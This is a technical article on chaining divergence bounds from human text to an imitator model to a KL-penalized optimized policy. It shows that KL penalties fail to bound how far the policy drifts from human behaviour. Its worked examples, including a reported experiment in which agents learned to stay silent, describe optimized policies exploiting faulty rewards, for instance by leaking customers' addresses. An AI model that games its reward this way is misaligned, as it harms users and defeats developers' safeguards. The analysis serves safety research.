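# Chaining divergence bounds from humans to an imitator to an optimized policy

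## The three distributions and the ways to measure the gaps between them

Developers build most conversational language models in two stages. They first train a model to predict human-written text, which makes it an imitator of the people who wrote it. They then adjust the imitator by reinforcement learning. The model writes outputs, a reward function gives each one a number called the reward, and training shifts probability toward outputs with high rewards. Reward functions are imperfect measures of what developers want, and optimizing strongly against one can lead to repeated text, sudden changes of language or fluent nonsense. Most developers therefore add a penalty that grows as the adjusted model moves away from the imitator.

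The reasoning behind the penalty is that the imitator is close to people and the optimized model is close to the imitator, so the optimized model should be close to people. Both claims of closeness normally use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which does not satisfy the triangle inequality that would let us combine them. Other measures behave differently, as do other ways of training the imitator or limiting the optimization. To compare them, we need names for the three distributions, a few formulas, and attention to the order of the distributions in each formula.

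### One system, three distributions

Suppose a company wants a model that answers customers' letters. For any given letter, its staff would write some replies often, others rarely, and most strings of words never. Those probabilities form the human distribution, H. Nobody can write H down, but the company has samples from it in its old correspondence. The imitator, I, is the distribution over replies that a model learns from those samples. The company then trains the model to produce replies that customers rate highly, with a penalty for departing from I, and the result is the optimized policy, P. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action, which here is a reply. The divergence between H and I is the imitation gap, and the divergence between P and I is the optimization gap.

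Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the standard form of the second stage, in which training maximizes the reward minus λ·KL(P‖I). The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty for diverging from the imitator. Most implementations as of 2026 use this penalty, and their imitator is usually a model that developers have already trained on example requests and answers. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies the same arrangement but calls H, I and P the trusted, base and proposed policies. Demonstrators count as trusted if they reliably avoid the particular outcomes that the designers fear, even if they aren't good at everything.

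An invented example will supply numbers. Consider a single event, that the reply is empty. The staff send an empty reply once in a million letters. The imitator does so once in a hundred, because its training data did not suffice to rule empty replies out. The optimized policy does so once in ten, because the reward function happens to score silence generously. Lumping all non-empty replies together leaves three distributions with two outcomes each:

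- H: empty 0.000001, non-empty 0.999999
- I: empty 0.01, non-empty 0.99
- P: empty 0.1, non-empty 0.9

### Five measures

For two distributions A and B over the same outcomes, the KL divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(A\,\|\,B)=\sum_x A(x)\,\ln\frac{A(x)}{B(x)}.$$

KL(A‖B) is the average of ln(A/B) over samples from A. The logarithm is natural, so the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. If A is producing the samples, KL(A‖B) is the expected weight of evidence that each sample provides for A over B. Outcomes with A(x) = 0 contribute nothing, but a single outcome with A(x) > 0 and B(x) = 0 makes the sum infinite. In the example, KL(I‖H) = 0.01·ln(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99·ln(0.99/0.999999), which is 0.092 − 0.010, or 0.082 nats. In the other order, KL(H‖I) is 0.010 nats.

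Total variation (TV) is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any event E:

$$\mathrm{TV}(A,B)=\max_E |A(E)-B(E)|=\tfrac12\sum_x |A(x)-B(x)|.$$

The total variation distance runs from 0 to 1. Some papers, including van Erven and Harremoës (2012), *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, leave out the factor of one half, so bounds from different papers need checking before they are compared. In the example, the distance between P and I is 0.1 − 0.01 = 0.09.

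The Hellinger distance works on square roots of probabilities:

$$\mathrm{Hel}(A,B)=\sqrt{\sum_x\left(\sqrt{A(x)}-\sqrt{B(x)}\right)^2}.$$

Hellinger distance is the straight-line distance between two lists of square roots of probabilities, so it is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality. In this convention its maximum is √2. Square roots magnify small probabilities, so it reacts more strongly than TV to rare events. For H and I, the sum of squared differences is (0.001 − 0.1)² plus a small term from the non-empty replies, about 0.0098 in total. The square root of that sum is 0.099, about ten times the TV of 0.010.

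The Rényi divergences form a family with an adjustable order α:

$$D_\alpha(A\,\|\,B)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln\sum_x A(x)^{\alpha}B(x)^{1-\alpha}\qquad(\alpha>0,\ \alpha\neq 1).$$

As α approaches 1 from below, the formula approaches KL(A‖B), so D_1 is defined as KL(A‖B). For α above 1, the sum is the average, over samples from A, of the ratio A/B raised to the power α − 1, so a higher order gives large ratios more influence. Van Erven and Harremoës prove that D_α never decreases as α grows. They also note that D_½ is the only symmetric one and is a function of the Hellinger distance: D_½ = −2·ln(1 − Hel²/2). In the example, D_2(I‖H) = ln(0.01²/0.000001 + 0.99²/0.999999) = ln(100.98), or 4.61 nats, compared with 0.082 nats for KL(I‖H).

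At the top of the family sits the max-divergence,

$$D_\infty(A\,\|\,B)=\ln\max_x\frac{A(x)}{B(x)}.$$

For every outcome x, A(x) is at most e^{D_∞} times B(x), so a bound on D_∞ applies to each outcome and not just on average. In the example, D_∞(I‖H) = ln(10,000) = 9.21 nats. Privacy research also uses D_∞. As *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) explains, an algorithm is ε-differentially private when D_∞ between its output distributions on any two datasets that differ in one record is at most ε.

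| Measure | H first, I second | I first, H second | P first, I second | I first, P second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.010 | 0.082 | 0.144 | 0.071 |
| TV | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| Hellinger | 0.099 | 0.099 | 0.221 | 0.221 |
| D_2 | 0.010 | 4.61 | 0.598 | 0.086 |
| D_∞ | 0.010 | 9.21 | 2.30 | 0.095 |

With H first, KL, D_2 and D_∞ all give the same tiny value, although the imitator sends empty replies ten thousand times as often as the staff do. Van Erven and Harremoës show in an example that if A is B conditioned on some event, then D_α(A‖B) equals −ln B(event) at every order. The staff behave almost exactly like the imitator conditioned on writing something, which it does with probability 0.99, so every order gives about −ln(0.99), or 0.010. Raising the order therefore doesn't reveal the excess of empty replies while H comes first, but swapping the arguments does.

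### What each training objective controls

Log-likelihood training adjusts the imitator to minimize a loss, the average of −ln I(x) over samples of human text. This loss equals the entropy of H (a measure of how varied the human text is) plus KL(H‖I). The entropy does not depend on the imitator, so lowering the loss lowers KL(H‖I) by the same amount. The argument also applies to actions. Ke, Barnes and colleagues (2019) show in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* that behavior cloning, which uses supervised learning to train a robot to copy an expert's actions, minimizes KL from the expert to the learner.

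This direction penalizes the imitator for giving too little probability to what people do. An imitator that assigns zero probability to a sentence someone might write has an infinite imitation gap. Giving an outcome more probability than people do increases the gap only indirectly, because probabilities must sum to one and any probability given to inhuman text is taken from human text. If an imitator moves a share ε of its probability onto things people never do and scales everything else down evenly, the gap grows by −ln(1 − ε), which is roughly ε for small ε. The increase is the same whether the extra outputs are harmless typing errors or instructions for something dangerous.

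Ke and colleagues illustrate the consequence with demonstrators who steer around a tree, half to the left and half to the right. Their learner can represent only a single bell curve of fixed width, so to cover both routes under KL(H‖I) it puts probability on the space between them and often hits the tree. The learner's limited shape is partly responsible, because a learner that could represent two separate routes would not need to cover the middle. But KL(H‖I) also penalizes the crashes little, because it averages only over the demonstrators' behavior and no demonstrator drove through the middle.

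The optimization penalty, KL(P‖I), averages over the policy's own outputs. It increases when the policy favors outputs that are unlikely under the imitator, and if the imitator gives an outcome zero probability, any policy with a finite penalty must also give it zero. Cohen and colleagues regard this as the right kind of caution when the reference is trustworthy. The penalty for omitting outputs is small. If a policy drops a kind of reply that makes up 1% of the imitator's output and keeps the rest in proportion, the penalty is only 0.010 nats. If it drops half of the imitator's output in the same way, the penalty is ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

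The same contrast appears in distillation, where a small student model learns from a larger teacher. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (Liu, Wei and Zimmert, 2026) describes KL(teacher‖student) as pushing the student to cover the teacher's whole range of responses. It describes KL(student‖teacher) as letting a student of limited capacity concentrate on what it can represent, while discouraging responses to which the teacher assigns low probability.

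In the two-stage system, I is therefore the second argument in both gaps. The imitation gap averages over human text and the optimization gap averages over the policy's text, so neither averages over the imitator's text. Cohen and colleagues point out that a Bayesian imitator, which weights many hypotheses about the demonstrator by their fit to the data, can be relied on only to make KL(H‖I) small. No standard training objective controls KL(I‖H), the 0.082 entry in the table.

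### Adding over steps and adding over distributions

A language model writes a reply one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of the whole reply is the product of the token probabilities. The logarithm turns the product into a sum. Averaging that sum over replies from P gives the chain rule for KL:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,I)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\,\|\,I(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\big)\right].$$

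Here T is the length and x_{<t} is the text before token t. The left side is a sequence-level divergence, and each term on the right compares the two next-token distributions after the same beginning. The beginnings are drawn from the first argument, so the optimization gap measures disagreement after beginnings the policy produces, whereas KL(H‖I) measures it after beginnings that people wrote. The identity also holds for an agent acting in an environment. In the setting of Liu and colleagues, the environment's probabilities appear in both the numerator and the denominator and cancel, leaving only the differences between the policies' actions.

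Small divergences per token can add up to a large total. An average of 0.05 nats per token over 400 tokens gives 20 nats for the sequence. Since e²⁰ is about 485 million, a policy that always produces an output the imitator produces once in 485 million attempts also has a divergence of 20 nats from the imitator.

A policy's divergence can also be uneven over the course of a conversation. Cohen and colleagues trained agents to play a teacher in a written conversation, with Mixtral, an openly available language model, as the imitator and a reward for positive sentiment in the student's replies. They limited each agent's total divergence to 10 or 20 nats over a conversation of 256 tokens; the larger limit averages 0.08 nats per token. Much of the agents' divergence came in the first few turns, when they switched to saying nothing, and they then stayed silent with little further divergence. When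 the researchers lengthened the conversation but kept the same total limit, which lowered the average per token, empty replies became no rarer, and under the 20-nat limit they became more frequent. The evidence is thin, with three trained agents at each limit after the researchers discarded one that had learned poorly. It still supports their advice to think in terms of total divergence, because a per-token average hides a brief period of high divergence followed by a long period of low divergence.

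KL divergence obeys the chain rule but violates the triangle inequality. The two are easy to confuse because both involve adding divergences. The chain rule breaks the divergence between two distributions over a sequence into a sum over its steps. The triangle inequality relates three distributions over the same outcomes, and for KL it would read KL(P‖H) ≤ KL(P‖I) + KL(I‖H). So even though token divergences add up to the sequence divergence, the optimization gap KL(P‖I) and the imitation gap KL(I‖H) need not add up to a bound on KL(P‖H).

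TV is a true distance, so it satisfies the triangle inequality, but its per-step values give only an upper bound on the TV over a whole trajectory. Ke and colleagues bound the TV between two trajectory distributions by the number of steps times the average TV per step, averaged over states the learner visits. Like KL, the Rényi divergences of other finite orders lack the triangle inequality. The max-divergence satisfies it, because for any distributions A, B and C, the largest value of A/C is at most the largest value of A/B times the largest value of B/C. Rényi divergences of every order other than 1 add exactly over independent steps, but not in general over dependent ones.

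### From a divergence to a single event

A sequence-level divergence compares probabilities for every possible text, while a company worried about empty replies cares about one event. The data-processing inequality connects the two. If outputs from A and B go through the same procedure, which may discard information or add randomness, the divergence between the resulting distributions is never larger than the divergence between the original ones. Van Erven and Harremoës prove this for every Rényi order from 0 to ∞, which includes KL.

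Let the procedure be a check that reports only whether an event E occurred. Then, writing p for P(E) and q for I(E),

$$p\,\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\,\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}\;\le\;\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,I).$$

The left side is a two-outcome KL divergence of the kind in the table. If the imitator sends empty replies 1% of the time, a policy that sends them 10% of the time must have an optimization gap of at least 0.144 nats over whole replies, whatever else it has changed. Conversely, a measured gap of 0.144 nats limits the policy's rate of empty replies to at most 10%. The same limit applies to any other event that has a 1% probability under the imitator, including events nobody thought to check.

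At 20 nats, the cap is very loose. It allows the policy to make an event certain if the imitator gives that event a probability above about two in a billion. If the imitator gives an event a probability of one in a trillion, the policy can still give it about 74%.

The max-divergence gives a much tighter bound, because P(E) can be at most e^{D_∞(P‖I)} times I(E). With D_∞(P‖I) = 2.30, as in the example, the one-in-a-trillion event can become at most about ten times as likely, or one in a hundred billion. TV bounds the difference in probability instead of the ratio, so a TV of 0.09 would let the same event rise to 9%.

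## Why two small KL divergences do not add up

The bounds on single events compare the policy with the imitator. The company, though, wants to know how far its policy is from its staff, which is KL(P‖H). Splitting a logarithm relates that distance to the two gaps. For every reply x,

$$\ln\frac{P(x)}{H(x)}=\ln\frac{P(x)}{I(x)}+\ln\frac{I(x)}{H(x)},$$

and averaging both sides over replies from P gives the change-of-measure identity:

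$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,H)=\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,I)+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\left[\ln\frac{I(x)}{H(x)}\right].$$

*On the Properties of Kullback-Leibler Divergence Between Multivariate Gaussian Distributions* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) derives the same identity from a rule for Bregman divergences, a family that includes KL.

The first term on the right is the optimization gap. The last term resembles the imitation gap KL(I‖H), which is also an average of ln(I/H). But KL(I‖H) averages over the imitator's replies, and the identity averages over the policy's. Subtracting both gaps from KL(P‖H) leaves the amount by which the triangle inequality fails:

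$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,H)-\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,I)-\mathrm{KL}(I\,\|\,H)=\sum_x\big(P(x)-I(x)\big)\ln\frac{I(x)}{H(x)}.$$

This excess is positive when optimization has, on balance, moved probability toward replies with a high I/H, the ones the imitator overestimates most. In the empty-reply example, ln(I/H) is 9.21 for an empty reply and −0.010 for any other. The imitator sends empty replies 1% of the time, so ln(I/H) averages 0.082 nats over its replies. The policy sends them 10% of the time, so the average over its replies is 0.912 nats. KL(P‖H) is therefore 0.144 + 0.912 = 1.06 nats, more than four times the 0.226 nats we would get by adding KL(P‖I) and KL(I‖H).

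The excess can also be negative. If the reward function had penalized empty replies until the policy stopped sending them, KL(P‖I) would be 0.010 nats and KL(P‖H) only 0.000001, so the policy would be closer to the staff than the imitator was. The sign depends on whether the reward function favors the imitator's mistakes, and developers usually choose a reward function without knowing what those mistakes are. Cohen and colleagues expect optimization to steer the policy toward these mistakes, based on their experiment with the silent teachers and a theorem about Bayesian imitators.

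### An action that people never take

The same paper contains a very short proof that small gaps guarantee nothing about KL(P‖H). Suppose that people never take a certain action, and that the imitator takes it with probability ε/2 for some ε no greater than 1. Let the policy be identical to the imitator. Then:

- KL(P‖I) = 0
- KL(H‖I) = −ln(1 − ε/2), which is less than ε
- KL(P‖H) = ∞, because the policy sometimes does what people never do

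However small ε is, both gaps are at most ε and the distance from policy to human is infinite.

This counterexample works without any optimization because the imitation gap is measured in the direction KL(H‖I), and an action that only the imitator takes adds very little to that divergence.

KL(P‖H) is infinite only because the probability that people take the action is exactly zero. If ε is 0.01 and people take the action once in a billion times instead of never, KL(P‖H) drops to 0.072 nats. That is still 14 times the imitation gap of 0.005, but few developers would worry about it. The example also does not rule out a better imitation guarantee. KL(I‖H) is infinite when the imitator sometimes takes an action that people never take, so a developer who could bound KL(I‖H) would know that the imitator did not have this fault.

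### Two gaps in chain order

Suppose, then, that a developer does have a bound on KL(I‖H). The two gaps now form a chain from P to I and from I to H, as in an ordinary triangle inequality. A single event is enough to show that they still don't add up. Let its probabilities be:

- under P: 0.01
- under I: 0.0001
- under H: 0.0001·e^(−500)

Let the three distributions agree on the relative probabilities of everything else. The divergences are then

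$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,I)=0.01\ln 100+0.99\ln\tfrac{0.99}{0.9999}\approx 0.036,$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(I\,\|\,H)\approx 0.0001\cdot 500+0.9999\ln 0.9999\approx 0.050,$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,H)\approx 0.01\,(\ln 100+500)+0.99\ln 0.99\approx 5.04.$$

The KL divergences from imitator to human and from policy to imitator sum to 0.086 nats, but the divergence from policy to human is nearly sixty times that. The difference comes from the event where ln(I/H) is 500. The imitator produces this event once in ten thousand samples, which adds 0.05 to its average of ln(I/H), while the policy produces it once in a hundred, which adds 5 to the same average taken over the policy's samples.

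If KL(P‖I) and KL(I‖H) are held fixed, KL(P‖H) can grow without limit as the event becomes rarer under the imitator. Let q be the event's probability under I and p its probability under P. Holding KL(I‖H) at 0.050 as q shrinks requires ln(I/H) on the event to be about 0.05/q. The last term of the identity is then about 0.05·p/q, which is the imitation gap multiplied by the factor by which optimization has raised the event's probability. Raising the probability from q to p adds roughly p·ln(p/q) to KL(P‖I), so holding KL(P‖I) at 0.036 limits p. The limit is weak because the logarithm grows slowly, so p can fall much more slowly than q, and p/q grows without bound. For example, when q is one in a million, p can be 0.0048, which gives a KL(P‖H) of about 240 nats with the two gaps still at 0.036 and 0.050.

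Therefore, no function of the two gaps can bound KL(P‖H) for all distributions. Two guarantees compose cleanly if their bounds alone imply a finite bound on KL(P‖H), so a bound on KL(P‖I) does not compose cleanly with a bound on either KL(H‖I) or KL(I‖H).

A particular long text often has a probability as small as e^(−500). For example, if the staff would choose each token of a 100-token string with probability 0.7%, they would write the whole string with probability about e^(−500). Such a small probability is less believable for a kind of behavior, because a stuck key or a distracted clerk will produce almost anything more often than that. Less extreme numbers are enough to show the problem.

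### The running example

Let A now stand for a bad event, such as a reply that reveals another customer's address. The staff do this once in a billion replies, so H(A) = 10⁻⁹. The imitator was trained on too little data to rule it out and does it once in ten thousand replies, so I(A) = 10⁻⁴. As before, the distributions agree on the relative probabilities of everything else.

The imitation gap is tiny in both directions, with KL(H‖I) about 0.0001 nats and KL(I‖H) about 0.001 nats. Testing the imitator on human replies would probably not reveal the fault, because there is a 99.9% chance that a million staff replies would contain no instance of A.

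Now suppose the developer limits KL(P‖I) to 5 nats, half of the smaller limit that Cohen and colleagues set for their agents. If the reward function rates A above everything else, the optimal policy raises the probability of A and scales the other replies down in proportion. That brings P(A) to about 0.615, so the policy reveals an address in about six replies out of ten. On A, ln(I/H) is ln(100,000), or about 11.5, which adds 0.615 × 11.5, or 7.1 nats, to the 5 in the identity. KL(P‖H) is therefore about 12.1 nats, although the two small divergences add up to only 5.001.

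Other limits give the same pattern:

| Limit on KL(P‖I) | Largest possible P(A) | KL(P‖H) at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.023 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.155 | 2.79 |
| 5 | 0.615 | 12.1 |
| 9.21 | 1 | 20.7 |

In the last row, the policy always gives a reply in A. Its KL divergence is 9.21 nats from the imitator and 20.7 nats from the staff. Because of the imitator's error, each reply in A counts for 11.5 nats less when measured from the imitator than from the staff.

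Part of the danger comes from the 5-nat limit itself, which is loose even with perfect imitation. If the company could measure divergence from the staff directly and limited KL(P‖H) to 5 nats, a policy could still give A a probability of about 27%. The imperfect imitator more than doubles the probability of A that the limit allows, and it leaves the company believing that the policy is within about 5 nats of the staff when the divergence is 12 nats.

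### Gaussians, where a relaxed inequality holds

Some families of distributions do not allow such examples. The simplest consists of Gaussians (bell curves) with the same variance σ² and different means. Van Erven and Harremoës give the KL divergence between any two Gaussians on a line, and when the variances are equal their formula reduces to

$$\mathrm{KL}=\frac{(\mu_1-\mu_0)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

For Gaussians with equal variance, the square root of KL is proportional to the distance between the means, so it satisfies the triangle inequality: √KL(P‖H) is at most √KL(P‖I) + √KL(I‖H). If both KL(P‖I) and KL(I‖H) are ε, KL(P‖H) is at most (2√ε)², or 4ε. It reaches this maximum when both shifts are in the same direction. For example, a shift of one standard deviation gives a KL of 0.5 nats, and two such shifts in the same direction give 2 nats. The triangle inequality applied to KL itself would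 allow only 1 nat, so it fails even for these Gaussians, but by at most a factor of two.

Zhang and colleagues asked what happens when the variances differ too, in any number of dimensions. They proved that if KL(P‖I) is at most ε₁ and KL(I‖H) is at most ε₂, and all three distributions are Gaussian, then for small gaps

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,H)<3\varepsilon_1+3\varepsilon_2+2\sqrt{\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_2}$$

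up to terms that shrink faster than the gaps themselves. For two equal gaps this is 8ε. The bound does not depend on the number of dimensions. Their proof simplifies the problem by letting the difference in means and the difference in variances each use up the whole allowance, although in reality the two must share it.

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Relaxed Triangle Inequality for Kullback-Leibler Divergence Between Multivariate Gaussian Distributions*, kept the shared allowance and found the exact maximum. Let w(t) be the larger solution x of x − ln x = 1 + t. The largest possible value of KL(P‖H) is

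$$\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2+\tfrac12\big[w(2\varepsilon_1)-1\big]\big[w(2\varepsilon_2)-1\big].$$

For small gaps this is approximately ε₁ + ε₂ + 2√(ε₁ε₂), which equals (√ε₁ + √ε₂)². Two gaps of ε therefore give about 4ε, as they do when the variances are equal. According to Xiao and colleagues, earlier work on safe reinforcement learning used the 2021 bound to extend a guarantee from one step to several, and the new result halves the bound in that argument.

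The factor of four holds only while the gaps are small. In Xiao and colleagues' table, the maximum is 0.043 nats for two gaps of 0.01, 0.498 for two gaps of 0.1, and 8.14 for two gaps of 1. Still, the maximum is always finite. If the distributions in the running example were Gaussians with the same two gaps, 5 and 0.001 nats, the formula would limit KL(P‖H) to about 5.4 nats instead of 12.1.

These bounds use KL(I‖H), whereas likelihood training controls KL(H‖I). The difference in direction matters little for Gaussians. Zhang and colleagues also proved that if the KL between two Gaussians is a small ε in one direction, it is at most about ε + 2ε^1.5 in the other.

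### Why thin tails help

We rescale everything so that the imitator has mean 0 and variance 1. In the worst case, all three means coincide and the variances differ in one direction only, with the policy wider than the imitator and the human distribution narrower. Then ln(I/H) is a constant plus a multiple of x², so its average over P depends only on the policy's variance, which a small KL(P‖I) keeps close to 1. The multiple of x² is small when KL(I‖H) is small. The extra term in the exact formula is half the product of two small numbers, which are the formula's two brackets.

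A Gaussian imitator also has thin tails: its density falls like e^(−x²/2) away from the center. I/H is high only far from the center, and moving probability p out to distance x adds about p·x²/2 nats to the policy's KL divergence from the imitator. The gain in ln(I/H) also grows like p·x², so it is proportional to the added divergence at every distance.

This proportion fails when the imitator has heavier tails. We adapt an example from Van Erven and Harremoës. Let the imitator have density e^(−2|x|) and let H be a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. KL(I‖H) is only 0.17 nats. But moving probability out to distance x now adds only about 2x per unit of probability to KL(P‖I), while ln(I/H) still grows like x²/2. If the policy moves 0.5% of its samples to the neighborhood of x = 100, KL(P‖I) is at most 1 nat and KL(P‖H) rises to about 25. If it instead moves 0.05% to the neighborhood of x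 = 1,000, KL(P‖I) is still at most 1 nat, but KL(P‖H) rises to about 250.

The Gaussian result can apply to a robot whose policy draws each movement from a Gaussian, if the imitator and the human do too. Even then it covers only one decision at a time, because Gaussian movements in a complicated environment do not generally produce Gaussian trajectories. It helps little with language models, which assign probabilities to discrete strings and have nothing like a shared tail shape. An imitator that mixes in a distant Gaussian with weight 10⁻⁴ is no longer Gaussian either, and that small component could serve as A.

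### The Pythagorean inequality

KL also obeys an inequality that looks like the triangle inequality but points the other way. Take a convex set of distributions, which is a set that contains every mixture of its members, and let I be the member with the smallest KL(I‖H). This I is the information projection of H onto the set. Every other member P then satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,H)\ge \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,I)+\mathrm{KL}(I\,\|\,H).$$

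The sum of the gaps is now a lower bound on the distance from policy to human. In the running example, the imitator is the projection of H onto the set of distributions that give A a probability of at least 10⁻⁴, and the distance of 12.1 is larger than the sum of 5.001. The KL divergences add exactly if the set contains only distributions that give A a probability of exactly 10⁻⁴, because ln(I/H) then has the same average under P as under I. Zhang and colleagues note that Pythagorean bounds depend on the particular distributions involved, whereas their own bound depends only on the sizes of the two gaps.

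Log-likelihood training minimizes KL(H‖I) over its second argument, while an information projection minimizes over the first, so an imitator is not normally an information projection. *Geometric Aspects of Data-Processing of Markov Chains* (2022) treats the two separately. Minimizing over the second argument gives a reverse projection, which has its own Pythagorean inequality for sets that are closed under geometric averaging instead of mixing. For an imitator, that inequality would be KL(H‖P) ≥ KL(H‖I) + KL(I‖P), which is again a lower bound and does not involve KL(P‖H). The distributions that a neural network of fixed size can represent generally satisfy neither closure condition. Wang and Choi (2023), in *Information divergences of Markov chains and their applications*, prove a Pythagorean inequality for Rényi divergences and a weak triangle inequality that gives an upper bound but requires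 higher-order bounds on the gaps. Even a perfect information projection would give exact addition only for policies that leave certain averages unchanged, such as the probability of A, and a reward function that favors A pushes the policy to change that average.

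## Log-likelihood imitation followed by KL-penalized optimization

The usual combination of a small KL(H‖I) from log-likelihood training and a penalty on KL(P‖I) does not bound KL(P‖H), but it does limit how far the policy's reward can fall below the reward that people would earn.

### A guarantee about reward

Write reward(Q) for the average reward when a distribution Q produces the outputs. Optimization searches for the Q with the highest penalized reward, reward(Q) − λ·KL(Q‖I), and P is the Q with the highest value. H is also a candidate, so P must score at least as high as H:

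$$\mathrm{reward}(P)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,I)\;\ge\;\mathrm{reward}(H)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(H\,\|\,I).$$

KL(P‖I) is never negative, so we can drop it:

$$\mathrm{reward}(P)\;\ge\;\mathrm{reward}(H)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(H\,\|\,I).$$

If the company's staff would earn an average reward of 0.7, λ is 0.1 and KL(H‖I) is 0.5 nats, the policy earns at least 0.65. The inequality uses KL(H‖I), the direction that likelihood training controls, and doesn't need a triangle inequality. If policy optimization stops before it reaches the maximum penalized reward, the guarantee drops by the shortfall.

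The guarantee covers only the reward function that the developer used for training. If that function is faulty, a policy can satisfy the guarantee and still behave terribly. In the running example, suppose that a reply in A, which reveals another customer's address, earns a reward of 1 and any other reply earns 0. To find P we need a formula for the optimum, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives by setting the derivative of the penalized reward to zero:

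$$P(x)=\frac{I(x)\,e^{r(x)/\lambda}}{Z}.$$

Here r(x) is the reward of reply x, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Optimization therefore multiplies the odds of A by e^{1/λ}:

| λ | Guaranteed limit on the reward shortfall | P(A) | KL(P‖I) | KL(P‖H) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.00027 | 0.0001 | 0.003 |
| 0.2 | 0.00002 | 0.015 | 0.059 | 0.23 |
| 0.1033 | 0.00001 | 0.615 | 5.0 | 12.1 |
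| 0.05 | 0.000005 | 0.99998 | 9.21 | 20.7 |

As λ falls, the guarantee becomes tighter even though the policy moves further from the staff. Both can happen because the policy earns plenty of reward, all of it for revealing addresses. Roughly halving λ, from 0.2 to 0.1033, abruptly raises the rate of leaked addresses from 1.5% to 61.5%, so a developer who tunes λ by trial and error could easily set it too low.

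Substituting the formula for P into KL(H‖P) gives an exact expression for the distance from human to policy:

$$\mathrm{KL}(H\,\|\,P)=\mathrm{KL}(H\,\|\,I)-\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,I)+\frac{\mathrm{reward}(P)-\mathrm{reward}(H)}{\lambda}.$$

When rewards lie between 0 and 1, KL(H‖P) is therefore at most KL(H‖I) + 1/λ. So the standard pairing bounds the divergence that penalizes the policy for giving low probability to what people write. At λ = 0.1033, KL(H‖P) is only 0.96 nats, while KL(P‖H) is 12.1 nats. KL(H‖P) stays low because the policy still writes ordinary replies 38% of the time, in the same proportions as the imitator.

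Developers can at least measure changes in this distance. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) points out that an agent without access to the expert's policy can compute KL(expert‖policy) from demonstrations, but not KL(policy‖expert). In the example, a developer could notice that the average loss on staff replies rose by 0.96 nats after optimization. But the loss would rise by the same amount if the policy devoted 61.5% of its output to effusive thanks, which the staff never write.

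### How many demonstrations the guarantee needs

Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues (2023), in *Demonstration-Regularized RL*, worked out how the reward guarantee improves with the number of demonstrations. In their simplest setting, an agent moves among S states, chooses one of K actions at each step, and stops after T steps. The imitator is a behavior-cloning policy. If the N demonstrations visited a state n times at a given step and took a certain action m of those times, the clone gives that action a probability of (m + 1)/(n + K). With probability at least 1 − δ, the imitation gap over the whole trajectory satisfies

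$$\mathrm{KL}(H\,\|\,I)\le\frac{6SKT\,\ln(2e^4N)\,\ln(12TN^2/\delta)+18KT}{N}.$$

Apart from the logarithms, the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/N, and Tiapkin and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. The constants are large. For a small problem with 100 states, 10 actions and 10 steps, the formula gives 41 nats after a million demonstrations and 0.08 nats after a billion, at 99% confidence. The real gap may be much smaller, so the formula is more useful for showing how fast the gap shrinks than for estimating its size.

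Adding 1 to every count keeps KL(H‖I) finite, as the bound requires. Without it, the clone would give zero probability to anything that people might do but didn't do in the demonstrations. But the added 1 also makes the clone overestimate every action that people never take, because each one gets a positive probability. In a state with 990 visits and ten possible actions, each action that no demonstrator took gets a probability of 1/1,000. If people never take one of those actions, KL(I‖H) is infinite. The more general version of the theorem, for other classes of policy, also assumes that every policy in the class gives every action at least some minimum probability.

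The optimization stage then works as above. If the demonstrators' reward is within ε_H of the best possible and training stops within ε of the maximum penalized reward, the policy's reward is within ε_H + ε + λ·KL(H‖I) of the best possible. Tiapkin and colleagues choose λ so that λ times their bound on the imitation gap equals ε, so a better imitator permits a stronger penalty. A stronger penalty also reduces the number of trial episodes their algorithm needs, which is proportional to 1/(λε). Ignoring logarithms, this number is T⁶S³K²/(Nε²), so doubling the number of demonstrations halves the number of trials.

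The result extends to rewards that a developer has to estimate from people's choices between pairs of trajectories, as in the training of conversational models. The clone generates the pairs, people choose the trajectory they prefer in each pair, and the developer fits a reward function to their choices. With enough demonstrations and comparisons, the policy comes close to the best possible value of the true reward, a stronger guarantee than one about the fitted reward. The large number of demonstrations permits a strong penalty, which keeps the policy near the clone, where the comparisons make the fitted reward accurate.

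This version assumes that people's choices depend only on the difference in true reward, according to a known formula, and that the developer's class of reward functions is suitable. It also requires enough comparisons to cover rare outcomes that matter. In the running example, one in 10,000 of the imitator's replies reveals an address, so 5,000 comparisons of two replies each would contain about one such reply. A developer who collected fewer comparisons than required, or used a weaker penalty than the theorem allows, would lose the protection.

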